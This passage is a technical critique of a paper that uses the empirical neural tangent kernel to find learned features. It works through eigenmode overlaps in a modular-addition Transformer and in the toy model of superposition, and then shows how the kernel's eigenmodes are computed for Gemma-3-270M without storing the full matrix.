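The overlap curve also calls for caution because positions 57 to 112 only form a natural block once the second cliff exists. Before that, the kernel has hundreds of modes with similar eigenvalues, and a tiny change in rank can move a mode into or out of the window. The curve reflects both the rotation of eigenvectors towards functions of a + b and the eigenvalues of those functions overtaking the rest.

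It is unclear whether the kernel could be used to detect such transitions in networks that nobody understands yet. The overlap is unsuitable as it stands because computing it requires the sum family, and an analyst who knows to look for that family already knows most of the algorithm. The gap in the eigenvalues is more promising because it needs no list of features, but it appears at the same time as the jump in accuracy, which a held-out test set would reveal with much less computation. Neither quantity has been shown to give an early warning. The repeats at p = 19, 23 and 31 cover the spectrum at the end of training and do not test the timing.

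A more useful experiment would include networks that never generalise, for example because they train on too few pairs. If a second cliff also appeared in those networks, it would mark some change in training other than generalisation. It would also help to fix in advance how large a gap counts as a cliff, and then to measure how often this rule signals a change when test accuracy stays the same.

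## A Transformer that learned modular addition

In the two-layer network, each block of eigenmodes contained nearly every function of two combinations of a and b, so the overlaps alone could not show that the network used waves. A Transformer that learned the same task allows a stricter test. It uses only a few of the available frequencies, and which ones it uses depends on the random seed. To match the features of a particular run, the eigenmodes must pick out a few directions from a much larger family.

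### Addition with a few frequencies

The Transformer reads the tokens a, b and "=". It looks up a and b in the same embedding matrix, which holds a vector for every number. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention heads move information from the positions of a and b to the position of "=". A layer of hidden units, the MLP, then processes the residual stream there. Its units are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. Finally, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score for each possible answer c.

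Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network adds modulo 113. For a frequency k, with ω = 2πk/p, their account has three steps:

1. The embedding matrix maps the two numbers to cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into waves in the sum, using cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb and the matching identity for the sine.
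3. The weights after the MLP compute cos ω(a + b − c) = cos ω(a + b) cos ωc + sin ω(a + b) sin ωc. For a given c, cos ωc and sin ωc are constants, so this step is linear.

The network adds up the results from a few key frequencies. A single frequency gives only a narrow margin. For p = 29 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.98. If the network also uses k = 12 with equal weight, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.38.

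The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied had five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The combined weights from the hidden units to the outputs were almost entirely a sum of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing any one key frequency from the outputs raised the loss significantly, and removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Networks trained with four other seeds had three or four key frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from seed to seed.

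A later paper revises step 2. Nanda and colleagues thought that some attention heads already multiply waves in a by waves in b. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, found that the inputs to the hidden units carry only sums of waves, cos ωa + cos ωb and sin ωa + sin ωb. This amounts to adding two points on a circle as vectors. The ReLUs then have to produce the waves in a + b, which a nonlinear function can do. For example, squaring both sums and subtracting gives

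(cos ωa + cos ωb)² − (sin ωa + sin ωb)² = 2(1 + cos ω(a − b)) cos ω(a + b)

The kernel can help decide between the two accounts because they differ on which features are present before the MLP. We call the sums of waves the A+B family and the waves in a + b the sum family.

### Why the kernel has to be split by layer

Lin's Transformer is a smaller version of this network, with p = 29, a residual stream of width 64, four attention heads and 256 hidden units. It trains on half of the 841 pairs with cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the network gives the right answer a lower probability.

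The network has no LayerNorm, which most Transformers use to rescale the residual stream to a standard size. Lin reports that this is partly why the eigenvalues differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so the full kernel mostly reflects the layer with the largest eigenvalues. Lin therefore computes a separate kernel for each of four groups of weights: the value and output matrices of the attention heads, the input matrix of the MLP, its output matrix, and the unembedding matrix.

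Another, more basic problem with the sum over layers is that rescaling the weights can change it without changing the network's outputs. For example, multiplying the weights into every hidden unit by 3 and dividing the weights out of it by 3 leaves the network's function unchanged, because a ReLU's output scales with its input. But the kernel of the MLP's output matrix becomes 9 times as large and that of its input matrix one-ninth as large, which changes their ratio by a factor of 81. Weight decay favours some of these scalings over others, but the ranking of features across layers still depends partly on the scaling.

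### The main run

Lin finds the key frequencies from the Fourier transform of the embedding matrix, without using the kernel. In the main run they are 1 and 12, so the A+B family and the sum family have four members each, and the maximum overlap with either is 4. (The embedding is not a perfect guide. In the network of Nanda and colleagues it contained a sixth frequency that the later layers hardly used.)

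| Weights | Modes | Overlap with A+B | Overlap with sum | Overlap with difference | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention value and output | 1–5 | 3.86 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| MLP input | 1–5 | 3.89 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| MLP output | 1–5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| MLP output | 6–9 | 0.02 | 3.94 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Unembedding | 1–5 | 0.02 | 3.97 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Unembedding | 6–9 | 3.92 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

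All four spectra drop sharply after the fifth eigenvalue, and those of the MLP output and the unembedding drop sharply again after the ninth. Two frequencies account for only four of the first five modes. Lin suggests that this leading block also contains "a zero mode or similar", meaning a nearly constant function. In the two-layer network, the constant mode had by far the largest eigenvalue. Here it seems to have a smaller eigenvalue and to mix with the waves, and Lin leaves the reason open.

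The reported random controls range from 0.10 to 0.16, well above the chance level for five modes and four features, which is 5 · 4/841 ≈ 0.02. A random draw would usually fall within about 0.01 of the chance level, so luck does not explain the difference, and Lin does not discuss it. The difference has little effect on the main result, since 3.86 is far above both the controls and the chance level.

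A stricter comparison accounts for the architecture. Because a and b share an embedding matrix, even an untrained network that attends equally to both will have a kernel that favours functions of the form g(a) + g(b). Excluding the constant, these functions form a 28-dimensional space. If the leading block consisted of the constant and four arbitrary directions from this space, its expected overlap with the four key directions would be 4 · 4/28 ≈ 0.57, whereas the observed values are 3.86 to 3.90. The same calculation for arbitrary functions of a + b also gives 0.57, compared with observed values of 3.94 and 3.97.

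The data cannot explain this selection. Multiplying all the numbers by a constant, like the doubling discussed for the two-layer network, exchanges the frequencies without changing the task, so the task does not favour 1 and 12 over other pairs. The objection that the two-layer network's first cliff reflects only the structure of the inputs therefore does not apply to the choice of frequencies here.

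The random starting weights might still favour some frequencies slightly. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for two-layer networks. Within each hidden unit, the frequency with the largest initial magnitude and the best-aligned phases grows fastest until it dominates. The dominant frequency differs from unit to unit, and together the units cover all frequencies. If something similar happens in the Transformer, the starting weights could already slightly favour frequencies 1 and 12. Computing the overlaps for the same seed before training would show how strong this preference is.

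The table is also relevant to the disagreement about step 2. The leading modes of the attention weights and the MLP's input matrix match sums of waves and hardly overlap with waves in a + b, which appear only from the MLP's output matrix onwards. This fits the account of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, in which the hidden units do the multiplication, but it is not decisive because weak product terms from the attention heads could lie in modes below the fifth.

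### Four further seeds

Lin repeated the analysis for the next four seeds, training each network for 4,000 epochs. If a network has k key frequencies, its leading block has 2k + 1 modes and the block after it has 2k.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 96.9% | 67.0% | 100% | 91.9% |
| Key frequencies | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Maximum overlap | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Attention value and output, leading block with A+B | 6.65 | 5.03 | 3.73 | 4.65 |
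| MLP input, leading block with A+B | 7.34 | 5.45 | 3.82 | 4.63 |
| MLP output, leading block with A+B | 7.28 | 5.33 | 2.92 | 3.72 |
| MLP output, next block with sum | 4.35 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 2.30 |
| Unembedding, leading block with sum | 6.41 | 4.36 | 3.94 | 4.26 |
| Unembedding, next block with A+B | 6.90 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 3.62 |

In every run, each block overlaps most with the same family as in the main run, but the overlap is often much less complete. For the attention weights, the MLP input and the unembedding, the runs rank in the same order by overlap, as a share of its maximum, as they do by test accuracy (from highest to lowest, runs 3, 1, 4 and 2). Four runs are too few to support a firm conclusion, especially since the number of key frequencies also varies.

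Run 2, with a test accuracy of 67%, has the weakest results. Its unembedding modes have an overlap of 4.36 out of 8 with the sum family. The test is also less sharp in this run, because with four key frequencies out of 14, eight arbitrary functions of a + b would score 8 · 8/28 ≈ 2.29. The unembedding modes exceed this baseline but match the sum family only partially. The MLP's output matrix scores 3.43, which is not far above the baseline.

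Most of these runs also lack sharp cliffs. Lin suspects that training had not converged and that the overlaps reflect alignment still in progress. This is plausible for run 2. Nanda and colleagues found that the generalising mechanism forms gradually before test accuracy jumps, and that weight decay removes the remains of memorisation afterwards, so a half-trained network should contain a mixture of the two. Lin's explanation is less obviously right for run 3, which already has perfect test accuracy. Training the same four seeds for longer would show whether it is correct.

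Without a cliff, it is hard to know where one block ends. For the MLP output in run 3, modes 1–5 have an overlap of 2.92 with the A+B family and 1.00 with the sum family, and modes 6–9 have 0.98 and 2.70. Overlaps with separate sets of eigenvectors add up, so the nine modes together reach 3.90 for A+B and 3.70 for the sum, out of a maximum of 4 each. The nine modes therefore capture nearly all of both families, but the boundary after mode 5 does not separate them. Lin could choose that boundary because he already knew the number of key frequencies from the embedding matrix. In a network that nobody had already analysed, he could not have got that number from the spectrum or anything else.

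### The last two matrices: the same result as PCA

For two of the four groups of weights in a one-layer Transformer, the layerwise kernels are simple enough that we can work out exactly how much of this result depends on gradients.

Let r(x) be the final residual stream at the "=" position and uᵢ the row of the unembedding matrix for answer i. Output i is uᵢ · r(x). As at any last linear layer, the per-class kernel is the Gram matrix of the activations that enter it:

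Kᵢᵢ(x, x′) = r(x) · r(x′)

To see why its eigenvectors match activation PCA, put the 841 activation vectors into the rows of a matrix R, so that K = RRᵀ. PCA without subtraction of the mean finds the eigenvectors of RᵀR. If v is one of them, with length 1 and a positive eigenvalue λ, then

RRᵀ(Rv) = R(RᵀRv) = λ(Rv)

so Rv is an eigenvector of K with the same eigenvalue. The entries of Rv are r(x) · v, the PCA scores of the inputs. The eigenmodes of the unembedding matrix are thus the PCA scores of the final activations, up to scale. The same holds for new inputs: the extended score F(x) is a multiple of r(x) · v. At most 64 modes can have nonzero eigenvalues, because the residual stream has 64 dimensions.

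For the MLP's output matrix, let h(x) be the vector of hidden activations. What the matrix adds to the residual stream affects output i only through an inner product with uᵢ. The gradient of output i with respect to what comes out of the matrix is therefore always uᵢ, and the kernel is

Kᵢᵢ(x, x′) = ‖uᵢ‖² (h(x) · h(x′))

The factor ‖uᵢ‖² depends on the answer but not on the inputs, so it scales the eigenvalues without changing the eigenvectors. Averaging over answers doesn't change the eigenvectors either. They are the uncentred PCA scores of the hidden activations.

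Every match with the sum family in the main run comes from these two matrices. The eNTK and uncentred activation PCA are therefore the same method here for the feature that matters most to the task, and the high overlaps are equally evidence for PCA. If the fifth mode is close to constant, the usual centred PCA would remove most of it and leave four modes per family.

The two matrices also share a weakness of activation PCA. The kernel of the MLP's output matrix does not depend on the values of that matrix, so a strong pattern in the hidden units receives a large eigenvalue even if the later weights do not use it. In the main run, modes 1–5 of the MLP output match the A+B family and the sum family comes second, although the right answer depends only on a + b. When Nanda and colleagues restricted the well-understood hidden units in their network to waves in a + b at the key frequencies, the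 loss fell by 77%. Much of the activity this removed therefore did not help with the task.

Waves in a − b are another example. In runs 1 and 4, the second block of the MLP output overlaps with the difference family by 2.43 out of 8 and 1.59 out of 6, respectively. As in the two-layer network, hidden units that multiply waves in a by waves in b produce waves in both a + b and a − b, whether or not later weights use the waves in a − b.

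### Earlier matrices: where gradients matter

For the MLP's input matrix, a second factor varies with the input. Let s(x) be the residual stream that enters the MLP, and let gₘ(x) be 1 if hidden unit m is active on x and 0 otherwise. Write cᵢₘ for the combined weight from unit m to output i. Then

Kᵢᵢ(x, x′) = [Σₘ cᵢₘ² gₘ(x) gₘ(x′)] (s(x) · s(x′))

The factor on the right is the Gram matrix of the activations. The factor in brackets sums the squared output weights of the hidden units that are active on both inputs. Two inputs therefore count as similar only if their activations are similar and they activate some of the same hidden units.

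A small example shows how this can change the result. Suppose two inputs have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2). Hidden unit 1 has input weights (1, −1) and output weight 2, and hidden unit 2 has input weights (−1, 1) and output weight 1. Unit 1 is active only on the first input and unit 2 only on the second. The Gram matrix of the activations has 5 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere, so its leading eigenvector, (1, 1)/√2, gives both inputs the same score. The kernel has 20 and 5 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, because the inputs share no active unit. Its leading eigenvector, (1, 0), gives the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0.

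The score for a new input is therefore linear in s(x) as long as the same units stay active, but the projection direction changes when units switch on or off. In principle, such a mode can detect a property that no single direction in the activations represents.

The attention weights have the same structure. Each head applies its value and output matrices to z(x), the attention-weighted average of the three residual streams. The kernel of the value matrix is the inner product of z(x) and z(x′) times the inner product of the gradients backpropagated to the matrix's output. In this network, only the output at "=" is used, so there is one such term for each head. If a matrix affects the output through several positions, as in a language model with many layers, its gradient is a sum over positions and the kernel is a sum over pairs of positions.

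This factoring also holds outside Transformers. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) and *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) derive it too, and *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) proves that the whole kernel of a deep fully connected network is a sum of such products. If the factor built from downstream gradients is nearly constant over the data, the eigenmodes are close to the PCA scores of the layer's input, so the eNTK can add information beyond PCA only to the extent that this factor varies.

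In the addition Transformer, the eNTK probably adds little to ordinary PCA, even for the earlier matrices. Their leading modes match the A+B family, which PCA also finds. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped the hidden units of trained Transformers by frequency and applied PCA to the inputs of one group. The first two components explained more than 99% of the variance and formed the disc that cos ωa + cos ωb and sin ωa + sin ωb trace out. The comparison is not exact, because their networks added modulo 59 and grouping the units by frequency made the task easier for PCA. A direct check would be to apply PCA to s(x) in Lin's network and measure its overlap with the same four directions. Lin compares the eNTK with activation PCA in the language model Gemma-3-270M, but not in this network.

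## The toy model of superposition

For the addition networks, activation PCA would find most of what the eNTK finds. But a layer with m dimensions has at most m principal components, and a network can store more than m features in it by using directions that are not orthogonal. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes a tiny network that does this. Its inputs are the ground-truth features, so we can use it to test whether eNTK eigenmodes can separate features that PCA has to merge.

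### The model

The input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is a feature. Feature i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

f(x) = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column wᵢ of W is the direction in which the hidden layer stores feature i. Because the network uses the same matrix for storing and rebuilding, output i is

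fᵢ(x) = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term inside the bracket is the feature itself, and the sum is interference from other features. Training minimises Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − fᵢ(x))², where the importance Iᵢ is the weight on feature i's squared error.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

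Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Storing a feature lowers the first sum, but any overlap between directions raises the second. A linear network does best by storing the m most important features in orthogonal directions, much as PCA would, and dropping the rest.

The ReLU changes this when features are rare. If only one feature is active, negative interference causes no error, because the ReLU maps it to zero, the correct output for an inactive feature. A negative bias can let the ReLU remove small positive interference too. Interference causes error mainly when several features are active at once, which happens less often as S rises.

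With five features and two hidden dimensions, the network stores the two most important features orthogonally when the inputs are dense. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features in two antipodal pairs (pairs of exactly opposite directions). At 90%, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon. In larger networks, the less important features enter superposition first.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. Depending on sparsity and relative importance, the network drops one feature or stores both with W = (1, −1), and Elhage and colleagues found sharp transitions between these solutions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well W = (1, −1) reconstructs features that are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The hidden layer holds only x₁ − x₂, so the ReLU outputs are correct unless both features are active,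 in which case both outputs are 0. The network explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 89% for p = 0.1 and approaches 100% as the features become rarer. The best linear readout of the hidden value explains 50%, regardless of p.

### The kernel in closed form

Let gᵢ(x) be 1 if output i is positive on x and 0 otherwise. We call the output open in the first case and shut in the second. The matrix W affects output i twice, once through the hidden layer and once through the column wᵢ that rebuilds the feature. The derivative with respect to column k is therefore gᵢ(x)(xₖwᵢ + [i = k]h), where the bracket is 1 if the equality holds and 0 otherwise. Multiplying two such derivatives and summing over k gives

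Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) = gᵢ(x) gⱼ(x′) { (wᵢ · wⱼ)(x · x′) + xⱼ(wᵢ · h′) + x′ᵢ(wⱼ · h) + [i = j](h · h′ + 1) }

Here h′ is the hidden layer on x′, and the 1 comes from the bias.

The product h · h′ alone would give only the modes of activation PCA. The other terms contain the raw inputs, so the kernel can have many more than m modes. The features are still separate in x, which gives the eNTK some advantage over PCA of the hidden layer. PCA of the inputs would not find the features either. They are independent and equally sparse, so they all have the same variance, and after the mean is subtracted no direction has more variance than any other.

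### Two features in one dimension

Suppose W = (1, −1) and the bias is held at zero, which removes the 1 from the formula. On the input (a, 0), the hidden value is a. Output 1 is active, and its gradient with respect to the two weights is (2a, 0). Output 2 is inactive because its value before the ReLU is −a. On the input (0, b), output 1 is inactive and output 2 has the gradient (0, −2b).

The kernel entry for two inputs that contain only the first feature, with strengths a and b, is 4ab, and the same holds for the second feature. The entry is zero when one input contains only the first feature and the other contains only the second. Each feature gets its own eigenmode, although the two share a single hidden dimension.

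The ReLU is responsible for this. The table gives the leading eigenvector for the two inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) under three methods.

| Method | Entry for (1, 0) | Entry for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation PCA, uncentred | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Per-class kernel of output 1, without the ReLU | 0.85 | −0.53 |
| Per-class kernel of output 1, with the ReLU | 1 | 0 |

In the flattened kernel, the eigenvalue of each feature's mode is four times the sum of that feature's squared strengths over the dataset. Unless this sum is the same for both features, the kernel's eigenvectors match the individual features without any rotation.

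The two features interfere when both are active. On the input (a, b) with a greater than b, output 1 is positive, output 2 is zero, and the gradient of output 1 is (2a − b, b). The kernel entry between output 1 on (a, b) and output 1 on the pure input (c, 0) is 4ac − 2bc. The entry between output 1 on (a, b) and output 2 on (0, c) is −2bc. For a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 1, these entries are 3 and −1, compared with 4 and 0 when b = 0. The features' modes mix more when the features occur together more often.

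Other arrangements also need a suitable bias. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.31, so with zero bias a feature also activates its neighbours' outputs. For output i, the kernel entry between an input with feature i at strength a and an input with a neighbouring feature at strength c is then 0.62ac. Any bias below −0.31 keeps the neighbours' outputs inactive and makes this entry zero.

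### Lin's experiment

In the third version of the paper, Lin trains networks with 50 features, importance 0.8ⁱ and three combinations of width and sparsity: m = 10 with S = 0.3, m = 10 with S = 0.9, and m = 40 with S = 0.9. The kernel covers 500 inputs and has 25,000 rows when flattened. In each case the spectrum has two cliffs, one at the number of features the network can reconstruct and the other at 50, the total number of features.

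Lin then compares the modes above the cliffs with the 50 features. After the gradients are rescaled, the heat map of cosine similarities shows a near one-to-one match. With high superposition, the matches form two lines in the heat map instead of the single line expected from a one-to-one match, and Lin does not explain why. The fourth version of the paper omits the whole experiment.

The clean separation in the two-feature example does not carry over directly to these networks, because most inputs have several active features. With 50 features, an input has five active features on average at S = 0.9 and 35 at S = 0.3. Even at S = 0.9, only about 3% of inputs have exactly one. Sparsity still helps separate the features at S = 0.9. If two features have orthogonal directions and no bias, a parameter change that makes output 1 respond to feature 2 affects the output only when both features are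 active, which happens on 1% of inputs. A change that rescales feature 1 affects the output on 10% of inputs, so modes for single features tend to have larger eigenvalues than modes that link two features.

The set-up also makes a match easier to obtain, because the network has one output per feature and output i is already its estimate of feature i. Anthropic researchers, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, also interpret the model as a set of identity circuits in superposition, each of which copies one feature from input to output. The natural way to compare a flattened eigenvector with feature i is therefore to build a vector with the feature's values in the 500 entries for output i and zeros elsewhere. A mode concentrated on one output will then resemble at most one feature, whatever its entries within that block.

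### What the two cliffs count

Lin reports no untrained control for this model in any version. The closed form gives some idea of what one might show, at least in the dense case (m = 10, S = 0.3).

Suppose the network stores the ten most important features in orthogonal directions of length 1 and drops the other 40, as a linear network would. For a dropped feature, the best output is its average value, so the network learns a positive bias and the output stays open. With 35 active features per input, all inputs also look fairly similar. As a rough approximation, replace each of them by the average input, in which every feature has the value 0.35, and treat all outputs as open. With q for the sum of the columns of W, the kernel becomes

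Kᵢⱼ = 0.35² {50 wᵢ · wⱼ + wᵢ · q + wⱼ · q + [i = j]‖q‖²} + [i = j]

for every pair of inputs. Divided by 500, the number of inputs, its eigenvalues are 11.4 once, 8.4 for nine modes, 2.2 for 39 modes, 1.6 once, and zero for the rest. The spectrum drops after 10 modes and again after 50.

Both of Lin's cliffs therefore appear in this calculation, even though its inputs are identical and contain no information about which features are present. The first cliff comes from the term 50 wᵢ · wⱼ, which can raise the eigenvalues of at most ten modes because W has ten rows. The second comes from the number of outputs. Variation in real inputs adds more modes, but a rough estimate puts their eigenvalues at about 0.4 or less on the same scale. The outputs of stored features are also shut when the feature is absent, which lowers the first ten eigenvalues somewhat but does not eliminate the gap.

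The ten-row limit applies to random weights too, so an untrained network should also have ten raised modes, though their eigenvalues would be less even. The second cliff is more likely to depend on training. With random weights and zero biases, about a third of the outputs would be inactive on the average input, and the spectrum would start to fall before 50. If so, the cliff at 50 reflects something the network learned, but it learned only the averages of the 40 dropped features.

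The same problem affects the heat map. If wₖ is zero and output k is open, the kernel's block for that output reduces to h · h′ + 1, which does not depend on xₖ. Its leading mode gives all inputs similar scores, so it resembles a constant vector, whose cosine with a feature is √(3(1 − S))/2 in this model. For S = 0.3 this is 0.72, so a mode could appear to match a feature that the network has dropped. For S = 0.9 it is 0.27, so the two sparse settings are better evidence. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* defines its score without subtracting the mean to correct for this.

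A more demanding test would reduce each mode to one score per input without using the labels on the outputs. In the two-feature example, these scores would still recover the features from pure inputs. In the dense case, the leading modes would all give roughly the same score, which is the total activity of the input. The apparent matches would then disappear.

### Importance rescaling

The training loss weights the error in output i by its importance Iᵢ, but the derivation of the kernel assumed ordinary squared error. Lin corrects for this by multiplying the gradient of output i by Iᵢ^(β/2), which multiplies Kᵢⱼ by (IᵢIⱼ)^(β/2). In theory, β should be 1, because the weighted loss equals the ordinary squared error of a network with outputs √Iᵢ fᵢ, whose kernel is √(IᵢIⱼ) Kᵢⱼ.

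The modes match all 50 features nearly one-to-one at β = 0.3, but at β = 1 they show mainly the important features. Importance falls by a factor of about 56,000 from the first feature to the last. At β = 1, the corresponding blocks of the kernel are scaled by this full factor, so modes for the last features end up far down the spectrum. At β = 0.3, the factor is only 27.

Lin tried several values of β and shows results for values other than 0.3, so readers can inspect the choice. But an analyst without the list of features could not have known that 0.3 gives the cleanest picture, and the cleanest picture is not necessarily the most accurate. A network with ten hidden dimensions and dense inputs has no room for most of the 50 features, so a method that finds learned features should return mainly the important ones, as β = 1 does.

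The rescaling can also create a one-to-one match by itself. In the dense calculation, 39 modes for dropped features have the same eigenvalue, so their eigenvectors can be any mixture across outputs. Rescaling with β = 0.3 makes each output's block 6.5% smaller than the previous one, which breaks the ties so that each eigenvector corresponds to a single output, in order of importance. A heat map of these modes against the features would show a diagonal because the analyst supplied the order of the features through the rescaling. The rotation in the two-layer addition network similarly supplied the order of the numbers.

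Evaluating an untrained network with the same rescaling on the same 500 inputs would show how much of the match comes from the rescaling. Training a network in which all features are equally important would also help, because it would need no rescaling and any one-to-one match would have to come from the kernel itself.

### The spectrum of the weights alone

One can also study this model's features without gradients or data. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the eigenvalues of F = WWᵀ, an m × m matrix called the frame operator. F has the same nonzero eigenvalues as WᵀW, the matrix of inner products between feature directions, but does not depend on the order of the features.

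Their introductory example has five unit-length features in three dimensions. Three form an equilateral triangle in a plane, and the other two form an antipodal pair on the axis perpendicular to it. F has eigenvalue 3/2 on the plane, with multiplicity two, and eigenvalue 2 on the axis. When unit-length features share an eigenspace evenly, the eigenvalue is the number of features per dimension, which measures how tightly the network has packed them. Groups of features in different eigenspaces do not interfere with each other.

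To find out whether trained networks are this orderly, Ivanov and colleagues use a measure from Elhage and colleagues of how much of a dimension each feature occupies:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

A feature's fractional dimensionality is 1 if it has a dimension of its own, 1/2 if it belongs to an antipodal pair and 2/3 if it is a corner of a triangle. The sum over all features cannot exceed the rank of W, which is at most m. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the sum reaches m, every feature direction lies in a single eigenspace of F, so the features split into groups that do not interfere with each other. They trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The sum was close to m throughout, though at the highest sparsities a few features spread over several eigenspaces.

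For W = (1, −1), F is the single number 2. This correctly indicates that two features share one dimension, but F can't separate them. The eNTK can if the features rarely occur together, because unlike F it depends on the data and the ReLU. Assigning features to the eigenspaces of F also requires knowing the columns of W. In this model each column belongs to one input feature, so the columns are already labeled and neither method has to discover the features from scratch.

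The weights alone may be enough to count the features the network represents. Elhage and colleagues observe that ‖wᵢ‖² is close to 1 for represented features and close to 0 for the others, so the sum of these squared lengths, which is also the sum of the eigenvalues of F, is roughly the number of represented features. Lin's first cliff is supposed to fall at a similar number. Comparing the two numbers in each of the three settings would be an easy way to check whether the kernel adds anything to the count. The sweep by Ivanov and colleagues does not settle this, since all its features were equally important.

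The weight spectrum may also be harder to apply to other networks. Ivanov and colleagues have confirmed that the sum of the Dᵢ reaches its limit only in toy models, and they attribute the particularly clean results partly to this network being an autoencoder, whose loss depends on the weights only through WᵀW and the bias. The eNTK, by contrast, can be computed for any differentiable network, including a language model whose outputs do not have one label per feature.

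## Grammar features in the language model Gemma-3-270M

Lin uses grammar in place of a list of ground-truth features, because nobody knows most of the algorithm a language model has learned. Lin tests whether an eigenmode indicates that the model is about to predict, for example, a noun or a past-tense verb.

*Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* cites a 2022 result by Malladi and colleagues, who found that kernel regression with a pretrained language model's eNTK tracked the model's performance on several tasks after fine-tuning. The kernel may therefore contain features that help with those tasks, although Malladi and colleagues do not claim that it approximates the whole model.

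Lin uses Gemma-3-270M, a small open model from Google. It has 170 million parameters in its embedding and 100 million in its Transformer blocks (Lacombe and Kenealy, *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*, 2025). It has 18 blocks and a residual stream of width 640, and it scores each of 262,144 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Finding eigenmodes without storing the kernel

The main obstacle is the size of the matrices. For 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million parameters, the Jacobian has 10¹³ entries and takes up about 40,000 GB at four bytes per entry. With all of Gemma's outputs, it would take up about 100 million GB. *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) describes algorithms that compute the kernel orders of magnitude faster, but the finished matrix still has a row for every pair of input and output, which comes to 268 million rows for the 1,024 inputs in Lin's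 test.

Lin avoids storing either matrix by using Lanczos iteration, a standard algorithm that approximates the leading eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix from its products with vectors. Since K = JJᵀ, such a product is

Kv = J(Jᵀv)

Automatic differentiation computes JJᵀv in two steps. The vector u = Jᵀv is the gradient of a single number, the sum of all outputs weighted by the entries of v, so a backward pass computes it. Forward-mode differentiation then computes Ju, the rate at which the outputs change as the parameters move along u. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) applies the same algorithm to a related matrix with one row per parameter, using one forward and one backward pass per input for each product.

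The iteration starts from a unit vector v₁. Each step multiplies the newest vector by K, removes the parts of the result that lie along the vectors found so far, and scales the rest to length 1 to get the next vector. The first l vectors form an orthonormal basis of the Krylov subspace, the span of v₁, Kv₁, …, Kˡ⁻¹v₁. The numbers vᵢᵀKvⱼ form a small l × l matrix T. Because K is symmetric, T is zero except on the diagonal and right next to it, and a standard routine can find its eigenvectors. An eigenvector c of T gives the approximate eigenvector Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ of K. The leading modes become accurate first because each multiplication by K amplifies the components with large eigenvalues most.

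Lanczos iteration can approximate the largest eigenvalue quickly. In the linear model with eigenvalues 8, 1 and 0, if v₁ contains equal parts of the three eigenvectors, two products give a matrix T with rows (3, 3.56) and (3.56, 5.37), whose eigenvalues are 7.94 and 0.43. The larger is within 1% of 8, while the smaller is still far from 1. Lanczos iteration therefore suits a method that needs only the top of the spectrum.

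### Replacing 262,144 outputs with 640 numbers

Even a single vector v over all inputs and outputs has 268 million entries. But the model's output is f(x) = U r(x), where U is the unembedding matrix and r(x) is the final residual stream as it enters U. All 262,144 scores are linear functions of the entries of r(x), so Lin can work with those 640 numbers instead.

Let Jᵣ be the Jacobian of r over the dataset, and let A = I ⊗ U be the matrix that applies U to each input separately. Then J = AJᵣ and K = AJᵣJᵣᵀAᵀ. Define

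S = AᵀA = I ⊗ UᵀU

which applies the 640 × 640 matrix UᵀU to each input. The smaller kernel is

K̃ = S^½ JᵣJᵣᵀ S^½

To check that it has the same eigenvalues, suppose K̃w = λw and let v = AS^(−½)w. Since AᵀA = S,

Kv = AJᵣJᵣᵀ S S^(−½)w = AJᵣJᵣᵀ S^½ w = AS^(−½)K̃w = λv

So v is an eigenvector of the full kernel with the same eigenvalue, and it has the same length as w because ‖v‖² = wᵀS^(−½)SS^(−½)w = ‖w‖². No nonzero eigenvalue is missing, because K maps every vector orthogonal to the columns of A to zero. The argument assumes that the columns of U are linearly independent, and it applies only to parameters before the unembedding.

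Without the matrix S, the kernel would describe changes in the residual stream and weight all 640 directions equally, even though the unembedding amplifies some more than others.

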